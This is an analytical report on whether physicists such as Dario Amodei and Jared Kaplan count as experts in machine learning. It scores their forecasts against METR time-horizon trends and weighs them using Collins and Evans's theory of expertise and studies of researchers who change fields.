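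Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that three of four measures of ability began improving faster. But reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater spending on running models arrived together, so the measures cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take controlled experiments like those Kaplan and colleagues ran for pretraining, which varied one quantity while holding the others fixed.

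### How far the fitted law reaches

A developer can use the fitted law to forecast the loss of the next model in a series trained on the same data by the same methods. Kaplan adds that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and the averages over many tasks support him. Predicting that a model will pass a certain exam or do a certain job also requires evidence about that task and about everything the developer will do after pretraining.

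Even the relation between compute and loss shifts as methods improve. McCandlish, the other lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. That is at most about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3, and less than outside observers had assumed. Anyone who had used a fixed scaling law to estimate Anthropic's compute from the quality of its models would have guessed too high.

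## How the forecasts of physics-trained laboratory leaders turned out

Scaling laws don't predict when AI will take over a particular kind of work, so anyone who names a date has to extend some other trend. Dario Amodei has publicly named dates more often than any other physicist in this report, and several of them have now passed. Jared Kaplan, his co-founder at Anthropic, has named a few, all still in the future. The record is therefore mostly Amodei's, which limits what we can learn from it about physicists in general.

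### How the forecasts are made

Amodei set out his general argument in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and summarised it for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that progress depends on the amount of compute, the amount and variety of data, and the length of training, and that clever new methods hardly matter. The training goal must also be one that a model can keep improving at, such as predicting text or winning rewards, and the computation must stay numerically stable. If he is right, a forecaster needs no theory of intelligence, because ability will keep rising for as long as companies increase the inputs.

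The forecasts then take four steps:

1. Choose a quantity that has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, such as compute, revenue or the length of task a model can finish.
2. Plot it on a logarithmic axis, where constant growth makes a straight line, and fit the line.
3. Extend the line to a future date.
4. Translate the result into human terms. Amodei described models as advancing from a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to professional work.

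People often misunderstand one another when they judge what a forecast implies. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, in three years, a model that was hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but he had assumed that such a model could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it could not.

Patel also objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw the same steady gains there as in pretraining, on many kinds of tasks. Outsiders cannot check this without Anthropic's data.

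### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line for AI ability comes from METR, which estimates how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. If a person needs time t, the chance that a model succeeds is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>β</sup>),

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's *time horizon*. For a task with t = H, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists estimates for models going back to 2019.

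If a horizon of H doubles every T days, it grows to H × 2<sup>n/T</sup> after n days. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Anthropic released that model in late November 2025, about 400 days before the end of 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period. At that rate, the horizon would be 5 × 2<sup>400/196.5</sup>, or about 20 hours, at the end of 2026. Other doubling times give quite different answers.

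| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) | Horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (all models) | 3.6 times | 20 hours | August 2028 | July 2030 |
| 165.3 days (since 2023, older set of tasks) | 4.6 times | 27 hours | March 2028 | October 2029 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023, newer set of tasks) | 6.9 times | 42 hours | September 2027 | December 2028 |

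The projected date when AI can complete year-long tasks shifts by about a year and a half depending on the doubling time used. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, interpreted the update as tenfold annual growth, which implies a doubling time of about 110 days. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

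Cotra made this extrapolation in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. METR then estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The fastest trend in the table gives 7.4 hours for that date. She concluded that she had been much too conservative. But METR had few tasks long enough to test the new model, so its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the values from all three trends.

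Later analyses support METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move every date in the table by five to eight months.

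Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that human time is an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked. Outside that range the relation was close to a straight line, which is reassuring for longer tasks. In November 2026 METR's own researchers reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

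### What Amodei and Kaplan predicted

In October 2024 Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though there were "also ways it could take much longer". He defined powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

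He was more specific in March 2025, at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Amodei thought that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. He also expected models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in two, three or maybe four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence". He added that the technology might stop improving within months, in which case people would spend the next ten years laughing at him.

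Amodei then made a forecast about jobs in May 2025. He restated it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" within one to five years. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that AI would "disrupt" those jobs, a weaker claim because a disrupted job may still exist. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

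The same essay put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". At Davos that month, according to a transcript by Versolexis, he said that models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most of a software engineer's work. *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's summary of the session, specifies that he meant doing it end to end. He told Patel there was a 90 percent chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and about an even chance that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

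By June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". The earliest date he considers plausible has thus moved from some time in 2026 to mid-2027. FutureSearch also lists him among the forecasters who moved their dates later between 2025 and 2026. On jobs, he now wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting losses but gave no percentage. In November 2026, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that Amodei was still warning about entry-level office work.

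Kaplan gave his main forecasts to the Guardian in December 2025. He expected AI to be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, or between late 2027 and late 2028. He also said his six-year-old son would never do better than AI at academic work such as an essay or a maths exam. He thought that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors.

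### How the forecasts did

| Kind of claim | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Hard to tell from an educated person in an hour's conversation (2023) | 2026 | Correct |
| Technical | Powerful AI "as early as 2026" (October 2024) | 2026 at the earliest | Not here, except in parts such as mathematics |
| Laboratory practice | AI writes 90 percent of code (March 2025) | June to September 2025 | Correct at Anthropic, by its own account; wrong for programming in general |
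| Laboratory practice | AI "may" write essentially all code (March 2025) | March 2026 | True of some engineers, not of the industry |
| Laboratory practice | AI does most of a software engineer's work (January 2026) | July 2026 to January 2027 | Apparently not yet |
| Economic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs displaced (May 2025) | May 2026 to May 2030 | No sign of it yet, but more than three years remain |
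| Economic | Anthropic's revenue growth slows somewhat (early 2026) | End of 2026 | Wrong up to September, because growth was faster |

Scorers disagree most about Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of the code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list on the forum LessWrong, rates it "false in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is not a meaningful measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks it as missed. Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. He had originally referred to "the code" without naming a company, so people had good reason to expect the forecast to apply more widely.

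Amodei called the share of code lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". On his scale, AI first writes 90 percent of the lines, then writes all of them, then does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks, and finally reduces demand for software engineers by 90 percent. These stages can be far apart. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

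Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, has arrived in some respects and not in others. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI has done less well at ordinary office work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's official forecast of late 2026 or early 2027 still has a few months left. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, fulfilling it would require AI that can automate nearly all the remote work of any single company in most fields. Hong's results make it unlikely that the models now on sale can do this.

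The forecast is also hard to refute because of the phrase "as early as": arrival in 2026 would have confirmed it, but arrival in 2035 would not refute it. The odds Amodei gave Patel are more useful because people can eventually compare many such odds with how often the predicted events happen, though a single forecast at even odds is almost no evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

The economic claims are the hardest to judge. Todd reported that no large effect on employment had appeared by October 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over two years. If firms were replacing office workers on a large scale while producing as much as before, output per hour should be rising quickly. This is evidence against an early start to the job losses, but the forecast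 runs to 2030, so it is too soon to say whether it was right.

Amodei's revenue forecast is easier to check. Anthropic's annualised revenue, the current rate multiplied up to a full year, had grown about tenfold each year and stood at roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Amodei guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Tenfold growth would have brought revenue to about $56 billion after nine months, and Todd puts the actual September figure at around $65 billion, so extrapolating the past trend would have been more accurate than Amodei's guess.

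### People without physics training

Physics training can explain the record only if people without it did worse in similar circumstances. Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

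| Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median in a survey of December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Hundreds of important ones solved by October 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | METR's horizon for 80 percent success reaches 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
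| Todd | A score of 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also did not fully appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, going from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. A physicist should be less likely to make the second mistake, but Todd made it despite having studied physics and philosophy at Oxford.

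The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is stronger evidence that people can forecast this way without a physics degree. The scenario's best-known author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a graduate student in philosophy before he worked on AI. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group estimated that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Cotra, who studied computer science, extrapolated the same kind of line as Amodei but erred in the opposite direction from him.

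The misses on the AI Forecast Ledger do not follow academic training either. Besides Amodei's claim about code, they include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Hinton studied psychology, Altman studied computer science without finishing his degree, and Musk has a bachelor's degree in physics. The site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026 and deliberately picks the most publicized ones, so its low success rate is not representative.

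Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and trained in computer science and neuroscience, would make a better comparison with Amodei, because he has similar inside knowledge. He gave a longer timeline than Amodei at Davos, and the next few years will show which of them was closer. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects predictions about AI's effect on the American economy, which may later be compared with Amodei's claims about jobs.

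### Extrapolation, inside knowledge, money and influence

Extrapolation explains much of the success on technical questions. Whatever they had studied, people who expected the recent trend to continue came closer than those who expected a return to the old one. Experts and superforecasters have since moved towards the extrapolators' view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact. But a trend line doesn't predict which abilities will come first. Amodei admitted to Patel that he would probably not have predicted the specific direction of code, where AI has advanced fastest.

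Inside knowledge better explains the forecast about code. Amodei introduced it with "what we are finding", and it came true first at his own company. He probably saw his engineers changing how they worked and assumed that other companies would soon do the same. Other companies were slower for reasons he later described, such as legal review, security checks and the need to persuade managers. He now expects two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy.

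Critics attribute Amodei's forecasts to commercial motives. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "ridiculous" to think AI would wipe out half of all jobs, but Amodei's claim was only about entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang also has a commercial interest, since public fear of unemployment could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

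Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were closer to the truth than those of forecasters with nothing to sell. This suggests that sales talk was not the main cause of the leaders' bold forecasts, though such forecasts help a company raise money. Commercial interest may still affect which forecasts leaders publicise and how vaguely they word them.

Amodei's spending is a useful check on whether he believes his forecasts, because he loses money if they are wrong. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was a year or two away. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, and that a company which bought $1 trillion of compute for 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He was confident about the technology but thought the revenue might lag by one or two years, possibly five. His purchases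 are consistent with that view, and they show that he does not trust his economic forecast enough to risk the company on it.

Laboratory leaders, unlike astronomers predicting an eclipse, can also help make their forecasts come true. Anthropic built a coding tool, promoted it heavily and had its own engineers use it, so the 90 percent figure was partly a plan. Conversely, Amodei says he warns about job losses so that governments and companies can prevent them. If they succeed, his forecast will look wrong because the warning worked.

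The same is true of powerful AI. In September 2026 Amodei argued for slowing down, and PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him hoping to gain "even an extra year or two" to make the models safer. If the companies did slow down, powerful AI would arrive later than he forecast, but the delay would not be evidence that he had extrapolated the trend wrongly.

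## When a physicist becomes a machine learning expert

People give weight to Amodei's and Kaplan's forecasts partly because they regard the two as experts in AI, though neither has a degree in the subject. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have a theory of expertise that does not require a degree. It also suggests how an outsider might tell whether a physicist has become an expert in machine learning.

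Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, start with their own position as sociologists who study scientists. A fieldworker arrives in a laboratory with no expertise, but after enough conversation with the scientists may acquire interactional expertise, which means knowing enough to discuss the work with them and hold their interest. Contributory expertise means knowing enough to add to the science. An *American Scientist* review of their 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*, describes an interactional expert as someone who can "talk the talk" but not "walk the walk".

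Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. The sheep farmers knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved on the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They also think that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism. The few who can settle a question are those who have done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theory. On this view, a physics doctorate does not by itself give someone authority in machine learning, and a physicist can gain that authority without a computer science degree.

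Experience in one science can help in another. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, and their example is the managers of large projects to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from violent events such as colliding stars. Such a manager may never have built a detector, but knows from earlier work in a related science what making a contribution involves. This experience does not always satisfy the specialists, one of whom complained that after two years his project's manager still did not understand what detecting gravitational waves meant.

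Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later tightened the idea in *Expertise revisited II*, where they argue that technical skill from an old field counts as expertise in a new one only if the person also has at least interactional expertise there. Otherwise the newcomer supplies what they call a deliverable, such as the solution to a set of equations, which the specialists must fit into their work. A physicist who fits a curve to numbers supplied by engineers is providing a deliverable, but one who can also say which training runs belong on the graph is doing more than that.

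### The imitation game

Collins tested his own interactional expertise. He had first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or help to build their equipment. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he describes a test in which one of these physicists put seven technical questions to him and to another specialist. Nine more specialists read the two sets of unnamed answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

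In 2015 he tried a harder version with eight new questions and more people. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
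| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

Only a handful of people took part, but the results cast doubt on the idea that physics is a general qualification. The astronomers and astrophysicists worked alongside the specialists, and the best of them had attended the specialists' talks and read their papers for committees, yet the group scored only two points more than the social scientists. The right-hand column shows a problem for non-experts too, because markers who did not know the subject could hardly tell the experts from the rest.

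Collins also found that his expertise was becoming outdated. On a question about the advantages of building a detector underground, he was sure that the physicists had got it wrong. His own answer, which blamed moving air for the main disturbance, had been right a decade earlier, but the physicists had since concluded that the main disturbance came from tiny ripples in the ground.

Collins felt the loss most in judging people. Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research, had caused a long controversy with his early claims to have detected the waves. In 1996 he published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. The specialists no longer trusted Weber, so they ignored a paper that might have looked worthy of a Nobel prize to an outsider. A newcomer to AI can learn the mathematics from books, but has to work among the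 people who produce the results to learn whose to distrust.

### Signs that an outsider can check

If fluent talk can fool specialists, and outsiders cannot mark technical answers, it makes more sense to look at what specialists do with a newcomer's work. Collins and Evans give no checklist, but four signs follow from their account:

- Specialists build on the work, using it to decide what to do next as well as citing it.
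- The newcomer can run experiments and work out why one has failed.
- The newcomer finds mistakes in other people's work.
- When specialists show that the newcomer is wrong, the newcomer changes course.

The last sign of expertise is that specialists bother to correct the physicist's mistakes, as they do with people they take seriously. By 1996, for example, they no longer did this for Weber.

### Kaplan from 2016 to 2020

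When Kaplan advised Open Philanthropy in May 2016, he was a physicist with an interest in AI. In 2020 he was the first author of the scaling laws paper. He had worked in the field for at most two years and still listed Johns Hopkins as his employer alongside OpenAI. The paper includes a statement of each author's contributions.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Leading the research | Kaplan and McCandlish, with equal credit |
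| Writing the optimised transformer code | Brown, Child, Gray and Radford |
| Building the text datasets | Wu, Chess and Radford |
| Experiments with LSTMs, an older type of network | Henighan |
| Guidance throughout | Amodei |

The four people known to have physics doctorates led the study, advised on it and ran a side comparison. The other six built the software and data it needed. Radford, Wu and Child had helped create GPT-2 the year before, and the study's text collection was an enlarged version of GPT-2's. Without such colleagues, a professor new to the field could hardly have compared models across such a range of sizes so soon.

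Kaplan clearly contributed more than a deliverable, since he and McCandlish led the research that produced the curves. It is harder to tell from the statement whether he was already a contributory expert or was leading with referred expertise, as the managers of the gravitational-wave projects did. "Led the research" could describe either, and the statement does not identify who ran the main training runs or fixed them when they failed.

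The later record is more helpful. Specialists built on the work almost at once. Developers sized their largest models by its rule, and DeepMind thought the rule important enough to check. Kaplan and Henighan also corrected the formula within a year by adding the missing floor. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, a specialist's objection backed by data, is weaker evidence that he could spot other people's mistakes, because it was as much a disagreement about policy as a correction.

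The evidence on running and debugging experiments is mixed. Several of the faults that Porian's team found in the 2020 study were mistakes in this kind of work. The physicists' inexperience may not explain them, since the experienced engineers on the paper did not prevent them either, and DeepMind's team made a programming mistake in its own fit two years later.

This evidence is enough to call Kaplan a contributory expert on how loss changes with scale, probably from 2020 and certainly by now. Whether he could have written the training code himself matters less than it seems, because few people on a large project could do all of their colleagues' jobs. He could also lose that status, since someone who runs a company's science and talks to its researchers every day will stay fluent but may gradually lose the ability to do the work.

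### What a conference paper proves about the KAN authors

A leading machine learning conference accepted the first paper on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, but that doesn't settle whether its physicist authors are experts in machine learning. Acceptance means that a few reviewers found one paper sound and interesting, and Weber's 1996 paper was also accepted for publication. Collins and colleagues observe that people usually regard peer reviewers as mainly interactional experts, so reviewers can approve work that they could not have done.

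The KAN paper had the opposite reception to Weber's. Specialists soon tested the design, and researchers in scientific computing began using it. Liu and his co-authors conceded points to their critics and narrowed their claims.

However, they left out the most important comparison, with a standard network that used splines. One might have expected a specialist in network design to think of it. The fairest conclusion is that they are contributory experts on small networks for scientific problems, and that their paper doesn't show whether they are competent with large language models.

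The paper is also better evidence about some of its authors than others. Ziming Liu, the first author, had done his doctorate on AI, so he is a physicist mainly in the sense that his degrees are from physics departments. Tegmark, the last author, came to AI much later in his career, and a senior author's contribution to a paper can be anything from daily collaboration to general advice. The sign that he can catch other people's errors comes from the study of sparse autoencoders he co-wrote, which cast doubt on an earlier result from Anthropic, but he was one of several authors on that study too.

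### Did the field come to the physicists?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the physicists had little to learn, because machine learning had become something they already knew how to do. Once the main question was how to use a given amount of compute, the work called for large controlled experiments, fitted curves and a willingness to extrapolate from them. Roberts's remark that the transformer made much of the older expertise in language processing obsolete supports this view.

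Collins and colleagues use the term "technical formulation" for deciding which kinds of expertise a problem needs. In Cumbria the scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and vegetation, which left the farmers out. If they had asked how to raise sheep on radioactive pasture, they would have needed the farmers. Similarly, designing a better language model calls for people who know about language and neural networks, while working out how loss depends on model size, data and compute also calls for people who are good at measuring things.

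The sceptic is partly right. Baidu's researchers were asking the second question in 2017, before Kaplan changed fields, so the physicists arrived at a good moment and deserve less credit for adapting than their rapid rise suggests. But the field did not become physics. Most of the problems with the 2020 rule involved details specific to neural networks, such as whether to count the last layer and how long to warm up the learning rate. Other people supplied the software and datasets.

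Whether a person's skills match a field now does not depend on how they came to match it. Collins's answer about underground detectors was wrong in 2015 even though he had once been right. Likewise, a physicist who meets the present standard of machine learning is an expert in it, even if that standard moved towards physics.

### What usually happens to people who change fields

Kaplan and Liu are only two cases, and larger studies suggest that changing fields usually reduces a researcher's impact. In the best-known of these, *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. They also found support for the idea that people leave behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts that took years to build. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot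 Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee of an earlier version praised the data but suggested other explanations, such as changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied people who had little established expertise to give up. They analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The researchers measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the wording of about ten million published abstracts.

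After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the study found that the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect. Once enrolled, students who had changed subject were about 11 percent less likely to graduate at any given time. They published as much as the others and received as many citations, and were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited. The study therefore does not support the idea that changing fields is a risk with a small chance of a brilliant result.

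The penalty is small, and the study is an imperfect guide to physicists in AI because its most common example of a very large change is from physics to astronomy, which few physicists would call a change of field. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, though the estimate was too uncertain for the researchers to rely on. This does fit the physicists who moved into AI. Kaplan, for example, already knew Amodei when he made the move.

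*Become a better you* (2021) reports the opposite result. The more scientists changed direction, the more likely their later papers were to receive more citations than their earlier ones, and the larger the gain. But this compares scientists with their own past, and the paper notes that they may have moved into a "hot" field where every paper receives more citations. Suppose a typical paper gets 10 citations in the old field and 30 in the new one. Someone who goes from 10 to 20 has doubled their citations but is still well below average in the new field. AI has been a very hot field, so a rise in a physicist's citations after moving into it is weak evidence of expertise.

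### Outsiders who solve problems

The best evidence in favour of outsiders comes from contests. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offered prizes for solutions. The companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them. People were more likely to win when they rated the problem as further from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, and the researchers attributed this to women being kept at the edge of the scientific establishment and so seeing problems differently.

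Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve a chemical engineering problem that had long held up a company. They also cite the British Parliament's 1714 offer of up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide it, but the practical solution came from John Harrison, a carpenter who made clocks.

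However, most of the problems on the site had already defeated the companies' own scientists, sometimes for years. The usual methods could solve few of them, which favoured people with unusual methods. The companies had also spelled out what would count as a solution. Physicists in AI work under similar conditions when they take on a stubborn question with a clear test, such as predicting a loss curve. The contests are a poor guide to open-ended research, where somebody first has to decide what the question is. Winning a contest also did not give a physicist the expertise of a chemical engineer.

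### The converts nobody has heard of

The same contests show how misleading it can be to look only at winners. During the study, 14,659 people downloaded at least one problem, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. Interviews with only the 59 winners would produce many stories about the value of an outsider's perspective, but many of the 934 entrants who won nothing were outsiders too.

Accounts of physicists in AI rely almost entirely on those who succeeded. Suppose ten physicists become prominent in the field. Physics would look like excellent preparation if 50 had tried and poor preparation if 5,000 had, but the ten careers alone wouldn't show how many tried. Even a known success rate would need to be compared with that of computer scientists, mathematicians or engineers of similar ability who joined the same companies at the same time. Nobody appears to have made that comparison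 for AI.

The judgment that Kaplan is an expert depends on his own work, so selection effects don't weaken it, but they do undermine any claim that he became one because of his physics. Companies such as OpenAI could also choose among many clever applicants, so their physicists' success may reflect how well they recruited.

### Neighbours

Most physicists who comment on AI fall somewhere between laboratory founders and complete outsiders. In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Watson proposed a status that suits them, epistemic neighbourliness. He compares fields to adjoining farms, whose owners know enough about each other's work to help and sometimes to notice a mistake. Ballantyne, by contrast, treats anyone who crosses into another field as suspect until they show otherwise.

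In Watson's main example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's advice to transplant bone marrow because the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to survive the procedure. The blood specialist is not an expert on cancer, but the two fields share enough knowledge about patient care to justify the objection, and the cancer specialist ought to take it seriously. On Watson's account, an expert in a neighbouring field has authority only where the two fields overlap. He counts Andrew Wakefield, the gastroenterologist who wrongly linked a vaccine to autism, as a trespasser because Wakefield used his standing as a doctor to speak as if he were a researcher in immunology.

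Physics and machine learning both involve fitting curves, estimating errors and analysing systems with very many interacting parts. A physicist who has never trained a network can reasonably object that a straight line on logarithmic axes does not prove a power law, and machine learning researchers should listen. But without further study, that physicist is not qualified to say how long a learning-rate warm-up should last or whether a benchmark measures anything useful.

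The weakness of the idea is that neighbours may overestimate the overlap. The astronomers and astrophysicists in Collins's test were close neighbours of the gravitational-wave physicists, even sharing a department with them, and they did badly. But the one who did best told Collins that the questions about noise and sensitivity had made some sense because both matter in ordinary astronomy too, which closely fits Watson's account.

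## Whether knowing how to train models qualifies someone to speak on danger, jobs and policy

Kaplan is an expert on how loss changes with scale, and Amodei has led the training of some of the largest models in the world. Politicians and journalists usually ask them instead whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whether it will put people out of work and which laws it needs. These questions are only partly technical. The answer to the one about work, for example, soon depends on facts that can't be learned in a laboratory.

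Suppose an office job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI takes over nine of them at almost no cost. Each worker can then do ten times as much work, because only the tenth task still takes time. If customers buy ten times as much of the work at the lower price, the number of jobs stays the same. If they buy three times as much, seven jobs in ten disappear, and if they buy twenty times as much, the number of jobs doubles. A laboratory can test whether AI does nine of the tasks or only six, but it cannot learn from a training run how much more bookkeeping or legal advice people would buy if it were cheap.

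Amodei has used both parts of this argument. According to Fortune (2026), in May he cited Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that a system's slowest part limits its speed. He also cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can increase demand. But he warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so new work may come too late for the people who lose their jobs.

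### Ballantyne's principle

Ballantyne argues that if experts answering hybridized questions notice that they lack another field's evidence, or the skills to interpret it, they have a reason to be less confident. The exception is when they also have a good defence. This reason doesn't make their view false, so Amodei could be right about jobs and still have too little basis for being sure.

An expert whose own method is good enough may not need others. Ballantyne agrees that a mechanic with a quick, reliable test for an engine fault need not also run a slower one. But someone who knows that a question needs evidence from two fields has reason to doubt that a test from only one of them is reliable.

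An expert with no defence for speaking outside their field can learn the other field or answer only narrower questions. But narrower questions often need knowledge from more than one field too. Even a seemingly technical question, such as whether a model will be able to do a junior lawyer's work by 2028, requires somebody who knows what junior lawyers do. The expert can also make the claim conditional. A laboratory leader can properly say that *if* demand for office work stays fixed, a model that does nine tasks in ten will remove nine jobs in ten. The usual hedges, "could" and "may", are less useful because the listener can't tell from them which assumption to check with an economist.

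### No precedent

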